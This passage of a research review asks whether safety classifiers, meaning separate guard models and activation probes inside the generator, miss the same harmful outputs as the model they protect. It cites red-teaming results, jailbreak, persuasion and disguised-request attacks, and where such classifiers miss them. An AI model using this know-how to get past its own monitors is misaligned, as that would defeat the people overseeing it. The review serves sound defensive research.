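Kim and colleagues also found that stronger models share more errors, but the two studies partly rely on the same leaderboard. Helm gives the finding more independent support. Both surveys date from 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in later models.

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned three larger models on labels from four smaller ones, across 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where they were less similar to the model that supplied the labels. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, which fell to −0.35 but remained significant after they controlled for the gap in accuracy. A guard model trained on another model's labels may therefore learn more when the two models are less similar.

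### Errors measured against a shared outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a much higher figure from forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean only slightly, to 0.78.

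For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from a 2014 study. By the standard formula for averaging, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3.

This correlation reflects more than shared mistakes, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each forecast then has a variance of 0.04, and if half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The errors have a covariance of 0.25 and a variance of 0.29 each, so their correlation is 0.86. The forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors are more correlated than the ones Spiro measured. Spiro did not measure human correlations directly, so the comparison with humans is fair only if the older study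 calculated errors the same way on similar questions.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a milder form of this problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error. The errors of two models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65, but any noise in the human ratings would raise that figure. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for two models from the same company, a difference that was not statistically significant.

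Spiro's other results give some evidence of a real shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Across five subject areas, the models' average bias was correlated with that of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's release (r = 0.87). Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from human writing. The models would then share a bias without sharing weights, but five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion (p = 0.053).

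### What surveys mean for the choice of a guard model

The Hugging Face results give the clearest comparison between related and unrelated models. In the regression, two average models with the same company and architecture choose the same wrong option about 54% of the time, compared with 40% for two that share neither and 13% by chance. Choosing an unrelated model removes about a third of the agreement above chance. A guard model from another family will probably have errors less correlated with the generator's than a related model would, but they will still be far from independent.

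A stronger guard may also be more similar to a strong generator, but it can still be the better choice, because a lower miss rate can outweigh a higher correlation between its errors and the generator's.

Surveys can't show why errors coincide. Models may have learned from the same web pages or the same fine-tuning data, or a question may have one especially tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case strong models that give the same correct answer are counted as sharing an error. This might contribute to the trend with accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that to establish causation, researchers would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

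Fixed exam questions also cannot show what happens when an attacker chooses the inputs. Like the verification experiments, the surveys mostly reflect shared gaps in ability. To find out what a common base model contributes, researchers have to control how they train the models.

### Reward models from the same pretraining run

The cleanest experiment of this kind uses reward models, which score a text by how likely people are to prefer it. Like a guard model, a reward model is usually a language model fine-tuned to judge text.

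Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Within a size, the pretrained copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. Some pairs of reward models therefore shared a pretraining run, while others came from separate runs on text from the same source.

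On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed about summaries that one of them had scored highest out of many. The table shows the largest models' average scores for the summary that one model scored highest out of 64. The average score without selection was 0.67.

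| Model giving the score | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model that chose the summary | 2.88 |
| Another model from the same pretraining run | 2.63 |
| A model from a different pretraining run | 2.35 |

Choosing the summary that a model scores highest favours summaries that the model overrates. Other models from the same run also overrated these summaries, and did so more than models from different runs. When each model picked the summary it scored highest from the 64 summaries, two models from the same run picked the same one 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs.

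This is relevant to attacks because choosing the best of 64 is a simple search for text that exploits a judge's errors. If an attacker searches in a similar way for text that one model treats as harmless, another model built from the same base may be more likely to accept it than one pretrained separately. However, the experiment tested quality scores rather than safety verdicts, and the models had at most 3 billion weights.

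Averaging the scores of several reward models reduced the problem, and it helped more when the models were pretrained separately than when they were only fine-tuned separately. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries higher than ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when five from the same pretraining run did, and 90.0% when five from different pretraining runs did.

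Even separately pretrained judges shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well with a group of them, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. A summarizer trained the same way doubled the length of its summaries. All the judges in a group had learned from the same preference data, so changing the pretraining run did not remove that source of shared error.

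### Values that survive fine-tuning

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a base model's preferences can persist in a reward model after fine-tuning. The researchers compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-word answer in its vocabulary.

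On word lists from psychology, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if their preferences really differed. The effect was medium-sized, with a standardized difference of 0.40 to 0.43.

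The same difference appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. To compare two of these, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as if it were itself a reward:

reward(word) = c + β·log(P_Llama(word) / P_Gemma(word)),

where c depends only on the question and β sets the scale. A positive logarithm means that Llama is more likely to give the word as an answer. Very unlikely words can produce huge ratios that make no practical difference, so the researchers weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew as the models got larger.

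Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data reduced it, and the Llama and Gemma models ended up much closer together with roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Qwen, a third family, still differed from both with that amount of data. Two reward models from other researchers still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 preferences, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's ability to generate text.

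This is good evidence that a common base can pass on a tendency, since the preference data and settings were the same for both. But preferring "love" to "freedom" is not a mistake, and the experiment didn't test whether a judge and a generator from the same base make the same errors. One-word answers are also very different from a verdict on a conversation.

### Traits passed on through training data

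A model can also pass on a trait to a related model through text it writes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues. In one example from the earlier work, researchers instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction but sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

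Nief and colleagues found that this effect depends heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, a common way of training low-rank adapters, and varied the rank, the width of an adapter's two thin matrices. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer occurred in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had also found it in GPT models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

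The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's standard system prompt, it named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, little of the effect remained.

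This sensitivity to the prompt might not protect a guard model, which typically gets the same judging instructions in training and in use. Training a guard with LoRA on text from a related generator could meet the conditions for transfer. The evidence for a risk is still limited. A liking for wolves is much simpler than a tendency to overlook harm, and training a student on its teacher's continuations of numbers differs from training a guard to label conversations. Comparing ranks and prompts within one model also can't show whether transfer requires a common base.

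### Evidence of limited transfer

Older work on social bias found that changing the pretrained model made little difference. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa for two tasks: identifying a person's occupation from an online biography, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The second task is similar to what today's safety classifiers do.

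Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the model's biases by adding random noise to its word representations, applying a bias-removal method, or replacing the pretrained weights with random ones. These changes greatly affected the bias measured in the base model but had little effect on bias in the finished classifiers. However strongly the researchers applied the bias-removal method, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she".

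Steed and colleagues examined whether toxicity classifiers made more errors on comments that mentioned particular groups, such as gay or Jewish people. They describe the error as flagging a harmless comment, although their printed formula counts toxic comments that a classifier missed. A one-standard-deviation increase in the base model's negative associations with a group was associated with a 3.7% increase in the error rate. A 10% increase in how often toxic fine-tuning comments mentioned the group was associated with a 6.3% increase.

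Some bias did transfer from the base model. Adding noise or removing pretraining modestly reduced the toxicity classifier's typical bias, though not its largest biases. Removing pretraining also lowered its accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the versions with and without pretraining are hard to compare. The fine-tuning data predicted bias better than the base model did, but balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in that data did not remove the occupation classifier's bias when it started from the pretrained model.

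*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more favourable result for changing the upstream model. The researchers fine-tuned a model to reduce bias, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it again for a new task without trying to reduce bias. The reduction in bias could carry over to the new task. Extra training may change what the model uses to classify text more thoroughly than adjusting its word representations does, which could explain why Steed and colleagues' result differed.

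### Fine-tuning a guard from the generator's base

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Steed and colleagues measured bias on the task the models were fine-tuned for, using about 130,000 comments or 400,000 biographies as training data. Christian and colleagues asked about abstract values, which preference data addresses only indirectly, and the gap between base models narrowed once they used around 100,000 examples. Eisenstein and colleagues saw both patterns in one experiment. Their reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but the pretraining run influenced them on texts unlike those they had trained on. Most likely, fine-tuning largely determines a judge's behaviour where its examples are relevant and plentiful, and the base model has more influence elsewhere. This is an inference, because the studies also differ in model size, age and training method.

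Sharing a base with the generator should therefore affect a fine-tuned guard model least on well-known kinds of harmful request and most on unfamiliar ones. Unfortunately, the generator's own safety training is also likely to work worst on unfamiliar requests. The widely used open guards were trained on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples, and Christian and colleagues still found differences between bases with that much data. The comparison is rough, because models learn different things from preference pairs and labelled conversations.

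Eisenstein and colleagues' results show why the choice of base model could matter even when two guards do equally well on a standard collection of harmful prompts. A better test would use new attacks and the generator's actual failures.

Measuring the effect of a common base directly would take two generators, from bases A and B, and two guards, fine-tuned from the same bases on identical data. Let m(A, B) be guard B's conditional miss rate for generator A, and so on for the other pairs. The average cost of a common base is then

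½[m(A, A) + m(B, B) − m(A, B) − m(B, A)].

If each guard misses 30% of the failures of the generator from its own base and 20% of the other generator's, sharing a base raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points. Because each guard judges both generators, the result isn't distorted if one guard is better than the other. Researchers could then repeat the test with misleading text added to the conversation. If the gap grew, the common base would be making the generator and guard more likely to follow the same text. None of these studies of base models measured that effect.

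## Direct tests of classifiers built inside the generator

A classifier built inside the generator shares more with it than a guard model fine-tuned from the same base, because it uses the generator's weights and usually its activations. If sharing makes two components fail together, the effect should be largest in these classifiers. Researchers have tested them on harmful requests and answers, so the results are more directly relevant to safety than those from mathematics problems or exam questions. However, most of the tests measure accuracy on a fixed set of texts, and only a few show what the classifier does when its own generator has failed.

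### From activations to a verdict

At each token in the user's message and the generator's answer, a probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from one or more layers and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The sum, called a logit, is positive if the probe rates the text as more likely harmful than harmless.

The score for a single token is noisy, so the system smooths it with the running average described earlier, which gives the newest token half the weight. If the average starts at zero and five tokens in a row score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, it becomes 0.05, 0.08, 0.49, 0.69 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.6, the system flags the text at the fourth token and can stop the answer there. If only the third token had scored 0.9, the average would have peaked at 0.49 and the answer would have continued. A plain average over a long text would be far less sensitive. In a text of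 10,000 tokens that otherwise score 0.1, 20 tokens scoring 0.9 would raise it only from 0.100 to 0.102.

Training a probe to work this way raises a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless words, and only one of them may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided this by weighting each token's contribution to the training error. If z_t is the smoothed logit at token t, the weight is

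w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens. For three tokens with logits of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is expensive. In training, the researchers smoothed the logits over 16 tokens. In use, they switched to the running average, which needs only one stored number.

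The paper estimates that running a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 takes only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion weights.

Another kind of classifier has its own final layer. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) added a question to the end of the user's prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The generator's existing layers processed the prompt and the question, and a retrained copy of the last layer then completed the answer with "harmful" or "not". This takes more compute than a probe, because the generator has to process the added question and the system has to run an extra layer.

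### Accuracy on fixed texts

The 2025 study compared probes and retrained layers with separate classifiers that Anthropic had fine-tuned from four smaller models in the same Claude 3 Sonnet family. The separate classifiers needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the largest model. All the classifiers were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons.

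About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and the classifiers had seen some of the types of alteration in training. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers, people whom a developer asks to attack its system, and each of these prompts had drawn a harmful answer from the model under attack. Many of the harmless prompts only sounded dangerous. The researchers scored each classifier with the logarithmic version of AUROC described earlier.

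| Classifier inside the generator | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | about 0.1% | Below the smallest separate model |
| Probe, running average | about 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe at the end of the added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained layer | about 4.25% | Slightly above the 25% model |

The compute figures for the first two probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

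The classifiers with retrained layers had a much higher error on data like their training examples than separate models that did equally well on the final test. They fitted the training data less closely but generalised better to unfamiliar prompts, which the researchers attribute to the larger model underneath. This is a point in favour of sharing weights, since an attacker is likely to send prompts that the training data did not cover.

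However, the test provides little evidence about joint failure. The classifiers judged only prompts. The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models, but the probes read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, which might have refused prompts that fooled the other models. Because probes might do worse when attacked directly, the researchers called for testing them that way before anyone deployed the method.

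#### Adapters

Krishna and colleagues tested adapters ranging from a linear probe to a "ladder", a much smaller copy of the generator that runs beside it and takes in its activations at every layer. Each adapter adds less than 1% to the generator's computation. They compared the adapters with a separate guard of about the same size and a full-size guard from the same base model. The table gives the AUROC for two base models on two of the four tasks: finding unsafe answers in the BeaverTails dataset and finding false statements in summaries from the SummEdits dataset.

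| Classifier | Qwen 2.5 7B: unsafe answers | Qwen 2.5 7B: false statements | Gemma 2 9B: unsafe answers | Gemma 2 9B: false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate guard | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generator, asked to judge | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Ladder | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Full-size separate guard | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

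At detecting unsafe answers, a small separate guard did about as well as a linear probe, and the ladder was only slightly better. Sharing helped far more with detecting false statements, where the classifier has to compare a summary with its source. The ladder came close to a full-size guard, which doubles the computation, though for Gemma and a Mistral model the full-size guard was better on every task.

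The second row shows that a model can do poorly at self-review even when a probe on the same weights does well. When asked directly whether an answer was unsafe, Qwen 2.5 7B did little better than chance, but a linear probe on its activations reached 0.90. The activations therefore held information that the model's verdict did not reflect. Part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on examples of what this collection counts as "unsafe" and the prompted model was not.

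#### Internal layers

Jiao and colleagues tested whether a guard model makes good use of the information in its own layers. They took the base models from which Meta and Alibaba had made four guards, left the weights unchanged, and trained a small classifier for each on selected units from all the layers. Each classifier had a higher average F1 on seven public datasets than the corresponding guard, by 3.3 points for Qwen3 4B and by 15 for Llama 3.2 1B. This comparison favours the classifiers because they were trained on examples from the same seven datasets, while the guards were used as released. But the classifiers also did better on a dataset of reasoning texts that they had not seen in training. Among probes on single layers, those on middle layers did best, ahead of those on the last layer, on which a guard's written verdict depends.

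All of these texts were fixed. Some of the reasoning texts came from a Qwen3 model, but the study didn't test whether a classifier inside a model catches that model's own failures. It shows that activations are useful for judging safety, but not how a generator's mistakes affect a classifier inside it.

The same paper also combines classifiers built on different base models. The two same-family pairs averaged 86.4 points and the four mixed-family pairs averaged 86.05, which doesn't support the paper's claim that mixed-family pairs tended to do better. Every pair that included Llama 3.1 8B did worse than that model's classifier alone. With so few pairs, the quality of the individual classifiers matters more than whether they come from the same family.

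### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* followed up the 2025 study with larger tests and direct attacks. It covers four successive systems for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each system, Anthropic paid red-teamers to find one strategy for getting answers to eight target questions. In the paper, a strategy counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

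| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and separate classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

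The second system is the one mentioned earlier that reads the user's messages along with the answer. Cunningham and colleagues reused their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, instead of training one specially for this. Red-teamers found four strategies that worked on all eight questions against the first system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found only one against the second, which took 100 hours.

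These numbers are small. If the two systems were equally robust and discoveries were independent, the second would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. An improvement is still plausible, because some answers look harmless when read without the question.

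The third system uses a small classifier to screen all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. It matched the second system's rate with less than a fifth of the compute. Nobody in the paid programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

#### The probe on recorded attacks

Before building the fourth system, the researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. They compared it with two separate classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from an internal model about a third as large. They set every threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats.

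The probe that used activations from all layers let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller separate classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku. Probes that used fewer layers, or were trained without the smoothing or the weighting, let more attacks through.

The 1.4% figure may be a share of all exchanges, not just those with harmful answers. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged it, and the paper doesn't give the number of exchanges that contained a harmful answer. If the figure does cover all exchanges, the classifier's miss rate on harmful answers is higher. It would be 2.8% if half the answers were harmful, for example, and 7% if a fifth were.

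The probe had a low rate, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Ordinary chats contain little advanced chemistry or biology, so classifiers with equal refusal rates on WildChat may still refuse scientists at different rates. The probe may have succeeded partly because it tends to flag technical text in these fields.

### Whether the probe's errors are independent

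Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier reduced the rate of successful attacks substantially below that of either alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers explain this difference using Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the same exchanges from least to most harmful. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two separate classifiers. The researchers conclude that the probe's signals complement those of a separate model.

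This correlation is between classifiers, so it doesn't show whether a probe inherits the generator's errors. The error correlation r in the theory of joint failure is between a classifier and the generator. A probe could differ from a separate classifier because it repeats some of the generator's mistakes. It would then add useful information on many attacks and still miss an unusually large share of the generator's failures.

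The lower correlation may also have little to do with sharing weights. The two separate classifiers are both fine-tuned language models from one company, while the probe is a linear formula applied to fixed activations. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the probe is a different method, and different methods tend to have different weaknesses. The probe also learned from different labels, the graded scores of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although the researchers report that ordinary labels worked about as well.

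Rank correlation is also an indirect measure of shared misses, because it covers the whole ordering, including the many attacks that every classifier catches easily. The gain from combining the classifiers is better evidence that their misses differ, but the comparison between the two pairs is uneven because the probe was more accurate than the smaller separate classifier. Adding the probe would probably have helped more even if the errors had been equally correlated. The researchers also chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, which inflates all the combined scores. This probably matters little for the probe, since equal weights did almost as well.

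A larger problem is that the paper doesn't say which model wrote the answers. The earlier red-teaming it describes targeted Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, but the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers most likely ran finished transcripts through Sonnet 4 and recorded its activations, which would make this an off-policy test in the sense used for self-review. Sonnet 4 might have refused many of the requests, and its activations while reading another model's harmful answer may differ from its activations while writing one.

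The attackers had also been targeting separate classifiers, not the probe. Some strategies may have survived in the collection because they got past a classifier similar to the two in the comparison. This could make the separate classifiers share more misses and make the probe look more independent than it would if the attackers had targeted it.

### The final system under direct attack

In the fourth system, the probe reads the activations of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every conversation. If its score passes a threshold, the system calls on a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

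final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in shadow mode, recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. That is well below the 0.38% refusal rate of Anthropic's original classifiers but slightly above the rates of the second and third systems. According to Anthropic, the complete system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

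Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no strategy that worked on all eight questions. Unlike the recorded attacks, these attempts targeted the model that contained the probe, so they partly address the warning in the 2025 study.

The result is evidence about the probe as well as the cascade, because the separate classifier sees only what the probe flags. A strategy that made Sonnet 4.5 comply and reliably kept the probe's score below the first threshold would have defeated the whole system. If such strategies had been easy to find, red-teamers should have found more than one vulnerability. But the first threshold was low enough to flag one conversation in 18. The probe might have done much worse with a higher threshold, and the result can't show how it would perform alone.

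The result also doesn't show that adding the probe made the system safer. If the fourth system were exactly as robust as the third, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. If it were only as robust as the first, the chance of a result this good would be about 15%. The tests also differed in other ways, because Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the payments before testing the third system. The evidence does support the claim that the fourth system uses about an eighth as much compute as the third and shows no sign of being easier to break.

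The attackers had access only through Anthropic's interface, not to the model's weights or activations. These tests don't cover attackers with an openly available model, who could measure how each change of wording affects the probe.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The case for probes depends partly on whether misleading text changes how a generator represents a request or only how readily it complies. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examined this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

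They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens that separate the request from the model's reply. At each layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. They then compared the model's mistakes with these two averages. Harmful requests that the model had accepted lay mostly closer to the harmful average at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless average just before the reply. Harmless requests that the model had refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations at the end of the request thus mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those just before the reply mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse.

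To test whether these signals affect the model's behaviour, the researchers took the difference between the two averages at each point, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. They then gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the question, adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. The question distinguishes their effects because a model that recognises harm should answer "Certainly".

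The harmfulness signal can serve as a classifier. For a request whose activations at layer l are h_l, the researchers computed

Δ = (1/L) Σ [cos(h_l, harmful average at l) − cos(h_l, harmless average at l)],

where L is the number of layers and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive Δ means "harmful". They called the method Latent Guard and needed only 200 requests to compute the averages.

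Their test comes closest to measuring a conditional miss rate, because it includes harmful requests that the same model had accepted. The table shows the share of these requests that each classifier missed, with Latent Guard first and Meta's separate Llama Guard 3 second.

| Type of request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6.1% / 54.5% | 40.7% / 62.7% | 45.4% / 40.6% |
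| Adversarial suffix | 0% / 0% | 9.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 2.2% |
| Persuasion | 58.4% / 100% | 35.0% / 93.2% | 25.0% / 82.2% |
| Jailbreak template | 0% / 24.0% | 0% / 50.0% | 46.5% / 8.6% |

Latent Guard missed fewer of its own generator's failures than Llama Guard 3 did in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and missed more in three. It also did better on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so its advantage didn't come from flagging everything. In several comparisons, a classifier that used only the generator's activations caught every one of the generator's failures. A classifier that shares the generator's weights and activations therefore doesn't necessarily fail when the generator does.

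Persuasive prompts are the most important exception for contextual bias. For some of them, Δ became negative, so the text that led the model to comply also moved the harmfulness signal. This is how a probe could inherit an error. But Llama Guard 3, which shares no activations with the generators, missed even more of these prompts, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the text. Some reworded requests may also have become milder than the originals, which would make "harmless" partly right.

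Consistent with this, Δ hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, even though the model now complied with them. A probe on the harmfulness signal would therefore still work after this kind of fine-tuning.

Llama Guard 3, which is built on a Llama 3.1 model, missed a larger share of the two Llama generators' failures than of Qwen's for three of the four types of request. This could reflect a weakness shared within the Llama family, but each generator produced a different set of failures, and some sets may have been harder to detect. Separating the two explanations would require testing a second guard built on Qwen.

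These models are small and several years old. Each classifier ran at its default threshold, so the classifiers' false-alarm rates were not equal. Latent Guard also reads only the request, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless.

### Long conversations and other unfamiliar inputs

A probe can be robust to the generator's mistakes and still fail on text unlike its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on long inputs made by surrounding a request with public code. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens.

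The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The disguised requests are ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to hide their purpose.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
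| Linear probe, running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe that took a plain average over tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. This is a severe contextual bias, since the surrounding code didn't make the requests any less harmful. However, the long and short attacks used different requests, so part of the gap could have another cause. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it also had trouble with long inputs, because many harmless tokens with small weights can together outweigh a few harmful ones.

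This bias came from the rule for combining the tokens, not from the generator. The same kind of linear probe caught over 98% of the long attacks when it used a running average, so the activations must still have carried the signal. But looking for the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, which offer more chances for a misleading peak. If harmless text produced such a peak once in 10 million tokens on average, a 1,000-token text would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token text about 8.6% of the time. The running-average probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

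Kramár and colleagues found two ways to reduce both kinds of error on long inputs. One was to train an attention probe on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much. The cheaper one was a windowed attention probe, which computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did nearly as well after training only on short inputs.

Neither solution helped much against multi-turn attacks or disguised requests. The windowed probe missed about 42% of the disguised requests, twice as many as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. This figure resembles a conditional miss rate because the researchers kept only disguised requests that drew harmful answers, but it is one only if the deployed generator wrote those answers. They say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

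The last two rows of the table compare two classifiers that run on the same large model. The prompted Flash model caught more of the multi-turn attacks and disguised requests, while the windowed probe caught more of the known jailbreaks. Classifiers that share weights can therefore have quite different weaknesses, depending on whether they read the activations directly or write out a verdict. Training probably also contributed, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had received only instructions.

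In the paper's main results table, one variant of the windowed probe has an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the variant outperformed all the prompted models. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a different weighting could change the ranking.

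A cascade in which the windowed probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to the prompted Flash had a lower error than either alone. A cheaper setting of the cascade still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap.

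## What deployed systems show

A guard model that developers download may have the same origin as their generator. The table lists five released guards and the model each was fine-tuned from.

| Guard model | Base model |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B for the first version, Llama 3 models for later ones |
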